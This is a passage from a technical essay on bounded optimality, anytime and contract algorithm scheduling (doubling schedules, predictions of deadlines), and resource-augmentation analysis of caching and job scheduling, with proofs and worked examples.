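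The code of l_U stays the same across the family, but the aspiration level has to change, which weakens the claim to have one program for every kind of time pressure. Setting the level exactly requires knowing how well the ABO program for that particular value function performs, which is much of what the universal program was meant to make unnecessary. The level can also depend on the complexity of the environment.

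Simon's satisficing agents also stop when they reach an aspiration level, but satisficing doesn't specify the rest of the agent's design. Russell and Subramanian's construction does, and it bases the aspiration level on the performance of an ABO program.

### The universal mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian also wrote a program that constructs l_U automatically and tried it on their simulated mail sorter. They made letters arrive at random and varied the average time between arrivals. Each average gives a different value function. The networks improved more slowly with run time than in the earlier simulation. A network that ran for t seconds had an accuracy of 1 − e^(−0.2t), compared with 1 − e^(−0.9t) before.

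For each arrival rate, they compared the universal program l_U on 4M with the bounded-optimal sequence for that rate on M. l_U had higher throughput and accuracy over the whole range of arrival rates, although each of the other sequences was designed for a single rate.

This agrees with Theorem 10, which implies that l_U cannot do worse in this comparison. But l_U had a machine four times as fast, so its lead doesn't show that a designer should prefer it on equal hardware. In the example with three rules and a uniform deadline, the best sequence on 4M earns 0.5775, slightly more than l_U's 0.5525. Nearly all of l_U's improvement over 0.25, the best value on M, therefore comes from the faster machine.

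### Dividing time among components

Many agents consist of several programs, where one program's output is another's input. If each program can trade time for quality, the designer has to decide how to divide the available time among them. Zilberstein and Russell studied this problem in several papers, including *Optimal Composition of Real-Time Systems* (1996).

*Real-Time Robot Deliberation by Compilation and Monitoring of Anytime Algorithms* (Zilberstein, 1994) gives the example of a speech recognizer. One component classifies the speaker's gender and accent, the next proposes possible utterances, and another checks whether they make sense linguistically. Time spent on an early component can improve the results of all the later ones. Each component therefore has a conditional performance profile, which gives the expected quality of its output as a function of its running time and the quality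 of its input.

Zilberstein solves a case with two components, such as diagnosis and then treatment in an automated repair system. After t seconds, the first has quality 1 − e^(−at) and the second 1 − e^(−bt), and the quality of the whole system is simply their sum. If the system has t seconds in total and diagnosis gets x of them, the best division makes an extra moment equally useful in either component:

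a e^(−ax) = b e^(−b(t − x))

Solving for x gives

x = (ln a − ln b + bt)/(a + b)

Suppose that a = 4, b = 0.5 and the system has 3 seconds. Diagnosis should get about 0.8 seconds and treatment 2.2, for a total quality of 1.63. An equal division gives 1.53, because diagnosis improves little after the first second. If the system has less than about half a second, the formula gives treatment a negative amount of time, so the system should spend all its time on diagnosis.

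Dividing the time is harder in larger systems. Zilberstein reports a proof that the general problem of deciding whether some division of the time reaches a given quality is NP-complete in the strong sense. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large class of other problems for which none is known. The proof shows that any method for dividing the time could also solve a known hard problem, packing a knapsack when some items may go in only if others do.

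However, an efficient method exists for systems that meet three conditions:

- No two components share the result of the same computation, so a diagram of the system is a tree.
- A better input to a component always gives a better output.
- No component has more than some fixed number of inputs.

The method starts with the components that receive the raw input. At each point where results come together, it finds the best way to divide every possible total time, records the resulting performance profile, and then treats everything up to that point as a single component. Storing the profiles in tables makes each step take constant time, so the total work is proportional to the number of components. Zilberstein reports that, under the three conditions, the result is also the best possible division for the whole system.

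This method fails when components share results. Suppose a robot processes a camera image once, and both its route planner and its object recognizer use the processed image. Time spent on the image improves both, so the designer cannot work out the best division of time for the planner without also considering the recognizer. Zilberstein developed approximate methods for such systems, but they do not guarantee the best division.

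These methods assume that the total time is known. Russell and Subramanian point out that the doubling construction removes this assumption for the whole system, as it does for a single program. The agent divides 1 second among the components and runs the system, then does the same with 2 seconds, 4 seconds and so on. The resulting program is UABO compared with all compositions of the same components, but it may still be far worse than a program built from other components.

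### Doubling once or twice

The designer needs to apply doubling only to the whole system, not also to each component. If a programmer uses doubling to make the diagnosis component interruptible and then applies it again to the complete repair system, the two slowdowns can multiply. The system may then need a machine up to 16 times as fast to match the best division of a known total time.

For example, suppose the system is interrupted after almost 127 seconds, just before a 64-second run ends. Its longest completed run took 32 seconds, of which diagnosis received 14.9. Inside the diagnosis component, the runs of 1, 2 and 4 seconds finished after a total of 7 seconds, but the 8-second run would have finished only at 15 seconds. The diagnosis therefore comes from the 4-second run. If the agent had known from the start that it had 127 seconds, and had given diagnosis the same share, that component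 could have run for 59 seconds without a break, almost 15 times as long.

The ratio approaches 16 in longer runs, and a third level of doubling would raise the limit to 64. The inner doubling is unnecessary because each component receives its time limit before it starts. Zilberstein therefore recommends building complex systems entirely from contract algorithms and then making the finished system interruptible. The conversion then increases the time needed by a factor of four, however many components the system has.

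## How small the constant can be made

The doubling construction has an acceleration ratio of four because the agent does not know its deadline. This ratio is one part of the speed factor k that researchers can calculate exactly. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that four is the minimum on one processor. The ratio changes if the agent has more processors, more problems to work on, or some idea of when the deadline will fall.

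### Why four is the minimum

The simplest proof is the one-processor case of an argument that Bernstein and colleagues published for any number of processors. Let G(n) be the total length of the first n runs, each longer than the one before. (A run that is no longer than an earlier one wastes time.) The nth run then has length G(n) − G(n − 1). Just before the next run ends, the elapsed time is G(n + 1), and the nth run is still the longest completed one. So if the acceleration ratio is r,

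G(n + 1) ≤ r (G(n) − G(n − 1))

Write p(n) for G(n + 1)/G(n), the factor by which the next run increases the total. Dividing by G(n) gives

p(n) ≤ r (1 − 1/p(n − 1))

Suppose that r is less than 4. For any positive number p,

p − r(1 − 1/p) = ((p − r/2)² + r(4 − r)/4)/p

The right-hand side is positive, so p(n) is always smaller than p(n − 1). The numerator is at least r(4 − r)/4 and p never exceeds its first value, so each drop is at least some fixed positive amount. After finitely many runs, p would fall below 1, which is impossible because the total running time cannot shrink as the agent does more work.

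With r = 3.9, for example, p can be at most 3.9 at first, then 2.9, then 2.56, and it keeps falling until the 19th run would need a negative length. But if the first run takes 1 second, the schedule keeps the ratio at 3.9 for every deadline up to about 187,000 seconds, or 52 hours. A designer who is sure that the deadline will come within two days can therefore get a constant slightly below four.

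The proof also assumes that every run starts from scratch. Bernstein and colleagues point out that some algorithms can save information from one run and use it to speed up the next. If a program could turn a 10-second run into an 11-second run with one more second of work, it would already be interruptible, and its ratio would be close to 1.

### Bids and searches

The same inequality appears in online bidding, where a player makes larger and larger bids until one reaches an unknown target, and pays the sum of all the bids. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) gives the example of a user who submits a job to a cloud service with longer and longer time limits. The worst target is just above the nth bid, because the player then pays G(n + 1) for a target of about G(n) − G(n − 1). The minimum ratio is therefore four here too.

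A robot that doesn't know which way an object lies along a line can search for it by walking some distance one way, returning to its starting point, walking further the other way, and so on. If the object is just beyond the end of the nth trip, the robot completes n + 1 round trips before reaching it on the next one. In the worst case, the robot walks 1 + 2r times the distance to the object, and the minimum r of 4 makes this 9 times the distance. Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein (2003) extended the connection to several robots and several paths in *Contract Algorithms and Robots on Rays*.

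Randomizing the bids lowers their average total. Suppose that each bid is e (about 2.718) times the last, and the player multiplies all of them by e^s, where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The first bid to reach a target u is then (e − 1)u on average, and the sum of the bids up to and including it is about e/(e − 1) times that bid. The average total is therefore about e × u, and Angelopoulos and Simon give a new proof that no random strategy has a lower ratio of average total to target.

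The same trick lowers the average ratio for a schedule of runs to e. But on a machine e times as fast as M, the random schedule has completed a long enough run by a given deadline only 54% of the time. It is guaranteed to match competing programs only on a machine 4.3 times as fast as M, a larger factor than the doubling schedule needs.

### More processors and more problems

With m processors, Bernstein and colleagues assign the runs to the processors in turn, making each run (m + 1)^(1/m) times as long as the one before. The acceleration ratio is

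(m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) / m

and they prove that no other schedule has a lower one. For two processors it is about 2.6. One processor runs the program for 1, 3, 9 and 27 seconds, and the other for 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6. Just before the 27-second run ends, 40 seconds have passed and the longest completed run took 15.6, which gives a ratio of 2.57. With four processors the limit is 1.87, with ten it is 1.4, and it approaches 1 as the number grows.

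Two processors at 2.6 times M's speed still execute more instructions in total than one at four times M's speed. The formula assumes that each run uses a single processor. If a programmer could split the program perfectly between two processors, each would need to be only twice as fast as M for ordinary doubling to match a single-processor rival.

Having several problems to solve raises the ratio. A trading program, for example, may need a price for any one of several stocks at any moment. López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel (2014), in *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving*, proved that for n problems on m processors the minimum is

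(n/m) × (1 + m/n)^(1 + n/m)

The smallest achievable constant depends only on the number of problems per processor. It is 4 for one problem per processor, 6.75 for two and 28.5 for ten. For two problems on one processor, the best schedule alternates between them and makes each run 1.5 times as long as the one before.

Researchers already knew of these schedules, but had proved them optimal only among schedules that take the problems in a fixed rotation. López-Ortiz and colleagues removed this restriction by swapping the labels of two problems whenever the one with the shorter completed run would get its next answer later, which never raises the ratio.

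Much of the increase comes from using a rival that is told in advance which problem will matter and works only on that one. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* also considers a rival that must answer all n problems. If this rival divides its time equally, the ratio on one processor falls from 6.75 to 3.375 for two problems and from 28.5 to 2.85 for ten.

All these ratios are for an interruption at the worst moment. López-Ortiz and colleagues also calculate the average ratio when the interruption is equally likely at any moment in a long period. With doubling on one processor, the ratio rises steadily from 2 to 4 between the end of one run and the end of the next, so it averages 3. Making each run 2.41 times as long as the last lowers the average only to 2.91.

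A grace period helps more. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms with Soft Deadlines* lets the agent continue after the interruption for a time proportional to the time already elapsed. If this extra time equals the elapsed time, an agent that uses doubling can always finish its current run, which is at least half as long as the time before the interruption.

### When the designer knows the odds

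Zilberstein and colleagues also studied the case where the designer knows the probability distribution of the deadline. If the designer also knows the program's performance profile, choosing the runs becomes a Markov decision process. Each time a run ends, the agent uses the elapsed time and its best answer so far to choose the length of the next run, maximizing the expected quality at the deadline. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, object that the resulting schedule offers no worst-case guarantee. If the distribution is wrong, the agent may have almost nothing at the deadline.

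*Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* shows how to use a distribution of deadlines while keeping the guarantee of four. If the runs extend backwards without end, only doubling schedules have a ratio of four, so the designer can choose only their scale, which determines when the runs end. For a deadline T, the longest completed run takes between T/4 and T/2, depending on the scale. If the designer picks the scale at random (uniformly in its logarithm), the average length is T/(4 ln 2). This holds for every T, so for any distribution of T, at least one scale does as well as the average over scales. With that scale, the average deadline is at most 4 ln 2, or about 2.77, times the average length of the longest completed run.

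For some distributions, no schedule with a guarantee of four does better. Suppose the deadline falls between D and 2D with probability density 2D/x², so that it averages 2D ln 2. A doubling schedule that completes a run at some time c in this range has a run of length c/2 if the deadline is at c or later, which has probability 2D/c − 1. Otherwise it has a run of length c/4. The average length is

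c/4 + (c/4)(2D/c − 1) = D/2

for every choice of c, and the ratio is 4 ln 2.

A designer who trusted this distribution completely could use a single run of length D, which would always finish in time and give a ratio of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. Keeping the guarantee exactly doubles the ratio in this case, but a single run would leave the agent with nothing if the deadline came before D.

More concentrated distributions leave more room for improvement. In a simulation with normally distributed deadlines whose standard deviation was 5% of the mean, the best of just four scales had a ratio of 2.51.

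### A prediction that may be wrong

Angelopoulos and Kamali study a single predicted deadline. One of their examples is a medical diagnosis system whose users will probably want an answer before a scheduled operation. Suppose the operation is in 60 minutes. If the system does successive runs of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 minutes, the last run ends three minutes too late. The longest completed run is 16 minutes, so the ratio of available time to longest completed run is 60/16 = 3.75.

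The designer can instead rescale the runs so that one ends at exactly 60 minutes. That run takes 30 minutes, the one before it 15, the one before that 7.5, and so on. The ratio is then 2 if the prediction is right and at most 4 if it is wrong.

A designer who trusts the prediction more can make the runs grow faster. If each run is b times as long as the previous one, the ratio is b/(b − 1) when a run ends at the deadline, and b²/(b − 1) in the worst case.

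| Growth factor b | Ratio if the prediction is right | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 5.33 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 11.1 |

Computer scientists call the ratio for a correct prediction the consistency of the schedule, and the worst-case ratio its robustness. For a worst-case ratio of r, the best possible consistency is

(r − √(r² − 4r))/2

Angelopoulos and Kamali derive this from a result about online bidding, but it also follows from the inequality for p(n). When r = 4.5, the inequality implies that p must decrease whenever it is above 3, so after many runs p cannot stay much above 3. The last run then takes at most about two thirds of the elapsed time, so the ratio is at least about 1.5.

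Random choices help a little. In online bidding with an expected worst-case ratio of 4, Angelopoulos and Simon reduce the consistency from 2 to about 1.72. The advantage is almost gone at a worst-case ratio of 5.

More seriously, the rescaled schedule relies on an exact prediction. If the operation starts one minute early, the 30-minute run has not finished, and the ratio rises from 2 to 3.93. *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* proves that every schedule with a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 4 has this problem, however small the error.

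Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer. If the designer aims for 54 minutes instead of 60, the last run before the operation takes 27 minutes. The ratio is 2.22 if the prediction is right, and at most 2.44 for any operation that starts between 54 and 66 minutes. They prove that no schedule that guarantees a ratio of 4 does better over this whole range of errors. An operation that starts just before 54 minutes still brings the ratio close to 4. A buffer large enough to cover an error of a third or more does not improve on 4.

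### Vaguer predictions and attitudes to risk

Sometimes the designer has several candidate deadlines. If the operation will start at either 60 or 90 minutes, a doubling schedule that completes a run at 60 has a ratio of 2 at the earlier time and 3 at the later one. One that completes a run at 90 has ratios of 2.67 and 2, so its worst case is better. For any k candidates, *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* proves that some schedule with a guarantee of four achieves a ratio of 2^(2 − 1/k) or better across them. This bound is 2.83 for two candidates and 3.73 for ten, so a long list is only slightly better than no prediction.

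Angelopoulos and Kamali also consider yes-or-no questions about when the deadline will fall. If the ratio must never exceed 4, even when answers are wrong, the best ratio with n correct answers is 2^(1 + 1/2^n), which is 2.83 for one answer and 2.18 for three. A single wrong answer can raise it to 4. They also describe a more cautious schedule that chooses among fewer scales. If at most a fraction p of the answers are wrong, its ratio is at most 2^(1 + 1/n + 2p), or 2.46 with ten answers and one mistake.

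Which doubling schedule is best also depends on how much risk the designer accepts. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* offers several measures for choosing between them. One is to minimize the largest gap between a schedule's ratio and the ideal value of 2, weighted by how much each prediction error matters. If all errors up to a third matter equally, the buffered schedule is best by this measure. Another is to minimize the average gap.

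A third measure, borrowed from finance, is the average result over only the worst cases. Suppose the operation has a 90% chance of starting at 60 minutes and a 10% chance of starting at 45. Completing a run at 60 gives a 30-minute run in the likely case and a 15-minute run in the other, for an average of 28.5. Completing a run at 45 gives a 22.5-minute run in both cases, so aiming for 60 is better on average. Over only the worst 20% of cases, the two schedules tie at 22.5 minutes, and over any smaller share of the worst cases, aiming for 45 is better.

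### When the prediction changes

A hospital may also postpone the operation while the system is running. Angelopoulos and Simon study schedules that the agent can revise if, at the end of a run, it receives a later predicted deadline. Suppose the designer accepts a worst-case ratio of 4.5 and makes each run three times as long as the one before, with a 40-minute run due to end at minute 60. At minute 20, just as a 13.3-minute run ends, the system is told that the operation will start at minute 80 instead.

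It cannot spend the remaining hour on a single run, because the guarantee requires a longer run to finish by minute 60. The best it can do is a run of 17.8 minutes followed by one of 42.2 minutes, which gives a ratio of 1.9 at minute 80. The ratio would be 2 with the old plan, and would have been 1.5 if the designer had known the new time from the start.

If the guarantee is exactly four, nothing can be revised, because each run must be twice as long as the last. For looser guarantees, Angelopoulos and Simon find the best revision by linear programming, a standard method for optimizing a quantity subject to inequalities. They use a similar method when the prediction is a distribution, and the best sequence for a looser guarantee then no longer grows by a fixed factor. In bidding tests with two equally likely targets, their method's consistency approached 1 as they loosened the guarantee,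 while that of strategies with fixed growth approached 2.

### The components keep their own constants

An agent built from slow programs also needs a faster machine to make up for their slowness, and better scheduling does not remove that need. If the largest speed factor among the universal program's parts is 200, as in the proof for the clumsy merge sort, doubling raises the required speed to 800 times M's. A correct prediction of the deadline would reduce this to 400 times, and using two processors without a prediction would reduce it to about 520 times for each. Even if the designer knew the deadline with certainty and ran the program only once, the factor of 200 would remain. Reducing it requires a better sorting program or a tighter proof about the existing one.

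## What a speed factor is worth in performance

A speed factor measures how much faster the machine would have to be, but not how much value the program loses on the current machine. The two can be very different. Suppose an agent has 10 seconds to answer, and it scores 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for no answer. The best program on M gives a perfect answer after 9 seconds.

Program X takes 10.1 seconds to find a perfect answer. On M it is always late and scores 0. On a machine 1% faster it finishes in exactly 10 seconds and scores 1, so it is ABO with k = 1.01.

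Program Y gives an answer of quality 0.99 after 1 second and never improves it. It scores 0.99 on M and would score the same on a machine a tenth as fast. But no speed-up raises its score to 1, so it is not ABO for any k.

To fit the worst-case definition, let the deadline be 10n seconds for a task of complexity n, and let X take 10.1n seconds on M, Y take n and the best program 9n. At every n, X still scores 0 on M and 1 on 1.01M, while Y scores 0.99 on M and no higher on any faster machine. X is therefore asymptotically bounded optimal and Y is not, even though Y scores far better on M.

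This happens because the value jumps at a single moment. When the value changes gradually with time, k limits the loss. Suppose each second of delay reduces the value by c, and a program acts at time t on M. Running it on a machine k times as fast would gain ct(1 − 1/k), so a program that needs the factor k to match its rivals is behind them on M by at most that much. If a program takes 7 seconds while a taxi waits at 0.05 per second, k = 1.01 limits the loss to about 0.0035.

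A similar limit holds if the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in a fixed period. On kM, a program's value is its average quality over a period k times as long. M covers the first 1/k of that longer period, and the quality in the rest is at most some maximum q, so

V(l, kM, **E**) ≤ V(l, M, **E**)/k + (1 − 1/k) q

If V_r is the best value on machine M, and a program l of quality q matches it on kM, a machine k times as fast, then l loses at most (k − 1)(q − V_r) on M. For example, the rule r3 has quality 0.7 and takes 7 seconds to run. When the deadline falls within 10 seconds, r3 needs a machine about 8.9% faster to match the best value of 0.25. The bound on its loss is therefore 0.089 × 0.45 = 0.04, which is exactly what r3 loses.

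### When the quicker agent wins

In a contest, as with a deadline, a small gain in speed can cause a large jump in performance. Suppose two trading programs compete for the same offers, and the first to respond gets each one. One responds in 1 millisecond and the other in 1.005, so on equal machines the slower program wins nothing. On a machine 1% faster than its rival's, it would respond in about 0.995 milliseconds and win every offer, so k = 1.01 is enough.

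ABO treats the opponent as part of the environment and leaves the opponent's machine unchanged, but in practice the opponent can buy the faster machine too. The response times are then 0.990 and 0.995 milliseconds, and the slower program still loses every time, because speeding up both sides by the same factor never changes which is quicker.

A speed factor that loses a program everything in that contest can matter very little in another. If two programs race to find a password by guessing at random, each one's chance of finding it first is proportional to its speed. A program that is slower by a factor of 1.01 then wins 49.75% of the races, a quarter of a percentage point less than it would at equal speed.

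### Extra memory for a cache

Researchers in scheduling and memory management have built a large theory on a comparison much like ABO's. They compare an algorithm with extra resources to an ideal algorithm without them, and call this resource augmentation. Roughgarden (2020), in *Resource Augmentation*, credits Bala Kalyanasundaram and Kirk Pruhs with making it a general method. They first presented their work in 1995, the year Russell and Subramanian proposed ABO. Sleator and Tarjan (1985) had already proved a theorem of this kind about caches.

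A cache is a small, fast memory that holds some of the pages of data stored in a larger, slower one. A page fault occurs when a program requests a page that is not in the cache. The computer must then fetch that page and remove another to make room. The ideal rule is to remove the page whose next request is furthest in the future, but in practice future requests are unknown. A common substitute, least recently used (LRU), removes the page that has gone longest without a request.

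When LRU and the ideal rule both have caches of 1,000 pages, some request sequences make LRU fault on every request and the ideal rule only once in 1,000. The same is true of any deterministic rule that works without information about future requests. Roughgarden calls this prediction absurdly pessimistic and points out that it also makes larger caches look worse relative to the ideal, contrary to experience.

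Sleator and Tarjan therefore let the caches differ in size. If LRU has room for c pages and the ideal rule for h, with h no larger than c, then on every sequence

LRU's faults ≤ c/(c − h + 1) × the ideal rule's faults + h

For the proof, Roughgarden cuts the sequence into blocks, each as long as possible without including more than c different pages. LRU faults at most once on each page in a block, so at most c times per block. He then shifts each block one request later. Just after the first request of an original block, the rival's cache holds the requested page and at most h − 1 others. The shifted block includes requests for c different pages other than that one, so the rival must fault at least c − h + 1 times.

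With twice the memory, LRU makes at most about twice as many faults as the ideal rule. No amount of memory brings the guaranteed factor down to 1 if the ideal rule's cache holds at least two pages. Sleator and Tarjan prove that every deterministic rule without knowledge of the future does as badly as the formula allows on some request sequences. A rule with a smaller cache than the ideal rule's has no bound, because it can fault on every request while the ideal rule never faults.

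Their method does separate good rules from bad ones. Under "last in, first out", the computer removes the page it fetched most recently. If a program fills all but one of the cache's slots and then alternates between two new pages, this rule faults on every request, while a rival with room for just two pages stops faulting once it has fetched both. A larger cache doesn't help, because the program can request more pages at the start and cause the same faults.

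Worst-case ABO would not distinguish these rules, because for every deterministic rule some sequence of n requests causes n faults. The rules therefore all have the same lowest value on M, and "last in, first out" meets the criterion with k = 1. Resource augmentation is stricter here because it compares two algorithms on the same input.

### Extra speed for a scheduler

Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs studied a single machine that receives jobs over time. The scheduler can interrupt a job and resume it later without loss, and it aims to minimize total flow time, the sum over all jobs of the time between arrival and completion. If the scheduler knows each job's length, the best method is to run the job with the shortest remaining time (SRPT).

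An operating system usually does not know how long a job will take. *A Little Clairvoyance Is All You Need* (Gupta, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1994 proof that, without this knowledge, no deterministic scheduler can guarantee a total within any constant factor of SRPT's. For n jobs, the worst ratio grows at least as fast as the cube root of n, or at least as fast as log n if the scheduler can make random choices. In the hard cases, the scheduler leaves jobs that are almost finished because it can't tell that they are.

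A slightly faster machine changes this. Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs analysed a scheduler that always works on the job that has received the least processing so far, and shares the machine equally between jobs that tie. On a machine of speed 1 + ε, its total flow time is at most

1 + 1/ε

times SRPT's on a machine of speed 1. This is almost the same as the formula for LRU with ε more memory.

| Extra resource | LRU's faults, relative to the ideal rule with 1,000 pages | Equal-sharing scheduler's flow time, relative to SRPT |
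|---|---|---|
| None | at most 1,000 times | no constant bound |
| 1% | at most 92 times | at most 101 times |
| 10% | at most 10.9 times | at most 11 times |
| 50% | at most 3 times | at most 3 times |
| 100% | at most 2 times | at most 2 times |

In Roughgarden's proof, the extra speed makes up for the scheduler's ignorance as follows. Over L seconds, the faster machine does (1 + ε)L units of work, while SRPT's machine does at most L. Suppose there are a jobs that SRPT has finished but the equal-sharing scheduler has not, and that the latter has done w units of work on each. SRPT has done more than w on each, so aw is less than L. The extra εL units must have gone to jobs that SRPT has not finished. If there are b of these, each has received at most w units, since the scheduler favours jobs that have received less. Therefore

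εaw < εL ≤ bw

and a is less than b/ε. At every moment, the equal-sharing scheduler has at most 1 + 1/ε times as many unfinished jobs as SRPT. Total flow time adds up the number of unfinished jobs over time, so it obeys the same bound. (The full proof also covers jobs that have received unequal amounts of work.)

An example from Roughgarden shows that a small speed-up can still leave a large loss. Suppose the original machine does one unit of work per second, and nine jobs of 1.101 units each arrive one second apart. On a machine 10% faster, the equal-sharing scheduler does 1.1 units of each job and then turns to the next, which has just arrived. After nine seconds it has finished none of them, although each needs only 0.001 more units. SRPT on the slower machine has finished eight.

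Later researchers proved that at speeds s of 2 or more, the equal-sharing scheduler's flow time is at most 2/s times SRPT's. At twice SRPT's speed, its flow time is therefore no greater than SRPT's, even though SRPT uses every job's length. This is the kind of inequality that ABO requires, with k = 2 and no remaining loss, and it holds on every input.

### Meeting deadlines on several machines

A job finished after its deadline earns no partial credit, so here too researchers look for a speed at which no deadlines are missed. With one machine, running the job with the earliest deadline first meets all the deadlines whenever any schedule can. With two or more machines, no scheduler can always do this without information about future jobs.

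Suppose two machines receive two jobs of 4.9 hours each, both due in 9.8 hours, and one job of 10 hours, due in 10 hours. To meet every deadline, one machine must start the long job at once while the other does the short jobs in turn. But the earliest-deadline rule starts both short jobs immediately, so it finishes the long one at 14.9 hours. It would need machines 1.49 times as fast to finish that job on time.

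Phillips, Stein and colleagues proved in *Optimal Time-Critical Scheduling Via Resource Augmentation* that 2 − 1/m times the speed is always enough for the earliest-deadline rule on m machines, or 1.5 times for two machines. They also proved that no scheduler can guarantee success with less than 1.2 times the speed, so the rule is not far from the best possible.

Their central lemma concerns the amount of work done. Suppose that two machines of speed 1.5 never stand idle while a job is waiting that could use them, and that at some time t they first fall behind another schedule on the original machines. They must then have done less work on some job j, which arrived L hours earlier. The other schedule has run j for at most L hours, so the faster machines have run it for y hours, with 1.5y less than L. For the remaining L − y hours, both were busy with other jobs. Their total work since j arrived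 is at least

3(L − y) + 1.5y = 3L − 1.5y > 2L

This is more than the original machines could have done in L hours, so the faster machines cannot have fallen behind.

This applies to deadlines if we consider only the jobs due by some time d. The earliest-deadline rule never delays them for jobs due later. If another schedule finishes all of them by d, the rule on the faster machines has done at least as much work on them by then, so it has finished them too.

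Roughgarden describes a comparable result for networks in which each driver chooses the quickest route. These selfish choices can cause much more delay than central planning. But if the delay on each link follows a standard formula for queues, doubling the capacity of every link reduces the total delay to no more than the best central plan achieves on the original network.

### Apples and oranges

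Roughgarden raises the obvious objection that these are "apples vs. oranges" comparisons, since one algorithm has more memory or speed while its rival knows the future. A designer cannot obtain the rival's foresight, and the extra hardware may be expensive. *Resource Augmentation Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Online Transportation Problem (2023)* studies a method that sends each arriving car to the nearest garage with a free space. If its garages have k times the capacity, with k at least 3, the total distance is at most 1 + 2/(k − 2) times the best possible with the original garages. The paper concedes that three times the capacity is a large requirement.

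As a defence, Roughgarden offers a two-step recipe. The designer first estimates how large a cache the ideal rule would need to keep faults at an acceptable number, then installs LRU with about twice that size. This can be easier than choosing the rule and the size together. The recipe works only if the ideal rule performs well enough in absolute terms and the designer can afford the extra memory. It also fails in a race between traders, where the opponent can follow the same recipe.

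Another defence treats extra speed as a lighter load. Suppose a scheduler matches its rival's flow time when its machines are s times as fast. Phillips and colleagues show that on the original machines, with jobs arriving 1/s as often, its flow time is at most s times the rival's. *Every Deterministic Nonclairvoyant Scheduler has a Suboptimal Load Threshold*, by Edmonds, considers jobs that can use several processors. Sharing the processors equally gives a constant ratio at any speed above 2, but not at 2 itself. Edmonds calls 2 the method's speed threshold and its inverse, one half, the load threshold. Designers can often measure a system's load, so they can judge whether such a guarantee applies.

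Extra speed can also hide what the algorithm lacks, such as information about job lengths. Gupta and colleagues give their scheduler no extra speed, but tell it a job's length when a fraction ε of it remains. Their method assumes that each job is as short as the evidence so far allows. Its ratio is 1/ε, rounded up to a whole number, which is the best any deterministic method can achieve. For example, if the scheduler learns the length when a fifth of the job remains, the ratio is 5.

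They then show that speed can replace this knowledge. A machine 1.25 times as fast finishes a job when the original machine would still have a fifth of it left. The scheduler on the faster machine can therefore copy the informed scheduler, leaving its machine idle while the informed scheduler finishes the job. Its ratio is also at most 5, the same bound that Kalyanasundaram and Pruhs's formula gives. Gupta and colleagues suggest that late information might replace extra speed in other problems too, allowing an "apples-to-apples comparison" with the optimum.

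But information can't always replace speed. Lindermayr and Schlöter (2026) point out in *Delayed-Clairvoyant Flow Time Scheduling via a Borrow Graph Analysis* that if some jobs matter more than others, a scheduler that has to handle jobs as they arrive cannot guarantee a constant ratio, even when it knows their lengths. Any fixed amount of extra speed makes a constant ratio possible. If all jobs arrive at the start and matter equally, though, no extra speed is needed. Li, Christianson and Li (2026) report in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* that sharing the machine equally between n jobs then has a ratio of at most 2n/(n + 1), which is always below 2.

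Phillips and colleagues propose judging the approach by whether it recommends sensible algorithms and reveals useful distinctions between them. It has done this for caches and schedulers partly because the algorithms used for comparison, SRPT and the ideal cache rule, are known and simple enough that we can follow their work moment by moment in a proof. The theorems also ignore the time the scheduler takes to decide. A proof that an agent program is ABO, however, must cover every program that fits on M.

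### Good value at most speeds

A guarantee that needs extra resources can also imply good performance without them. LRU with a doubled cache makes at most about twice as many faults as the ideal rule with the original cache. So if doubling LRU's cache would not halve its faults, LRU makes at most about four times as many faults as the ideal rule with the same cache. If doubling would at least halve the faults, this bound may not hold, but that can happen only about ten times before the share of requests that cause faults falls from 100% to 0.1%.

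Neal Young turned this argument into a theorem. For every sequence of requests, and for all but a small fraction of cache sizes up to some maximum, LRU either faults rarely or has at most a constant factor more faults than the ideal rule with the same cache. The constant grows if fewer exceptional sizes are allowed or if "rarely" is defined as a lower fault rate.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose values lie between 0 and 1, more speed never hurts, and a program l matches every rival with the same factor k at every original speed s:

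V(l, ksM, **E**) ≥ V(l', sM, **E**)

If the speed rises by a factor of k at each step, at most nine steps can increase l's value by more than 0.1, because ten would take it above 1. In any other step, from sM to ksM, l's value rises by at most 0.1. Since l on ksM does at least as well as any rival on sM, no rival on sM can beat l on sM by more than 0.1.

How useful this is depends on k. With k = 1.01, the nine exceptional steps together cover only about a 9% increase in speed. With k = 4, as in the doubling construction, they could cover an increase by a factor of 4^9, or about 260,000.

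The exceptional range can be narrow. Given a machine about 1.12 times as fast, program X matches the best program at every speed. Without that speedup, it does worse only on machines between 0.9 and 1.01 times as fast as M. Both programs miss the deadline on slower machines and meet it on faster ones. A designer who chooses a machine without regard to X would be unlikely to pick one in that range. But traders racing each other buy similar machines, so small differences in speed usually decide the result.

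### Limiting the lost value instead

A designer who cares about performance on M could drop the speed factor and limit the loss of value directly. A program l would then be acceptable if, for every rival l',

V(l, M, **E**) ≥ V(l', M, **E**) − η

where η is the largest loss the designer will tolerate. With η = 0.01, Y passes and X fails. Russell and Subramanian's own theorem about learned decision rules is a guarantee of this kind, although they did not build it into ABO.

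The main sacrifice is independence from the machine. A program that loses nothing on M can lose everything on a machine 1% slower, as r3 does when the deadline is exactly 7 seconds.

The designer must also decide how to measure the loss. Suppose a job arrives at hour 1,000 and needs one hour. One scheduler finishes it at hour 1,001 and another at hour 1,010. The second scheduler's completion time is less than 1% larger, but its flow time, which is measured from the job's arrival, is ten times as long. Phillips and colleagues note that, for scheduling in general, the same schedule minimizes total completion time and total flow time, but a schedule that nearly minimizes the first may do very poorly on the second. Worst-case ABO avoids this problem because it depends only on which of two values is larger.

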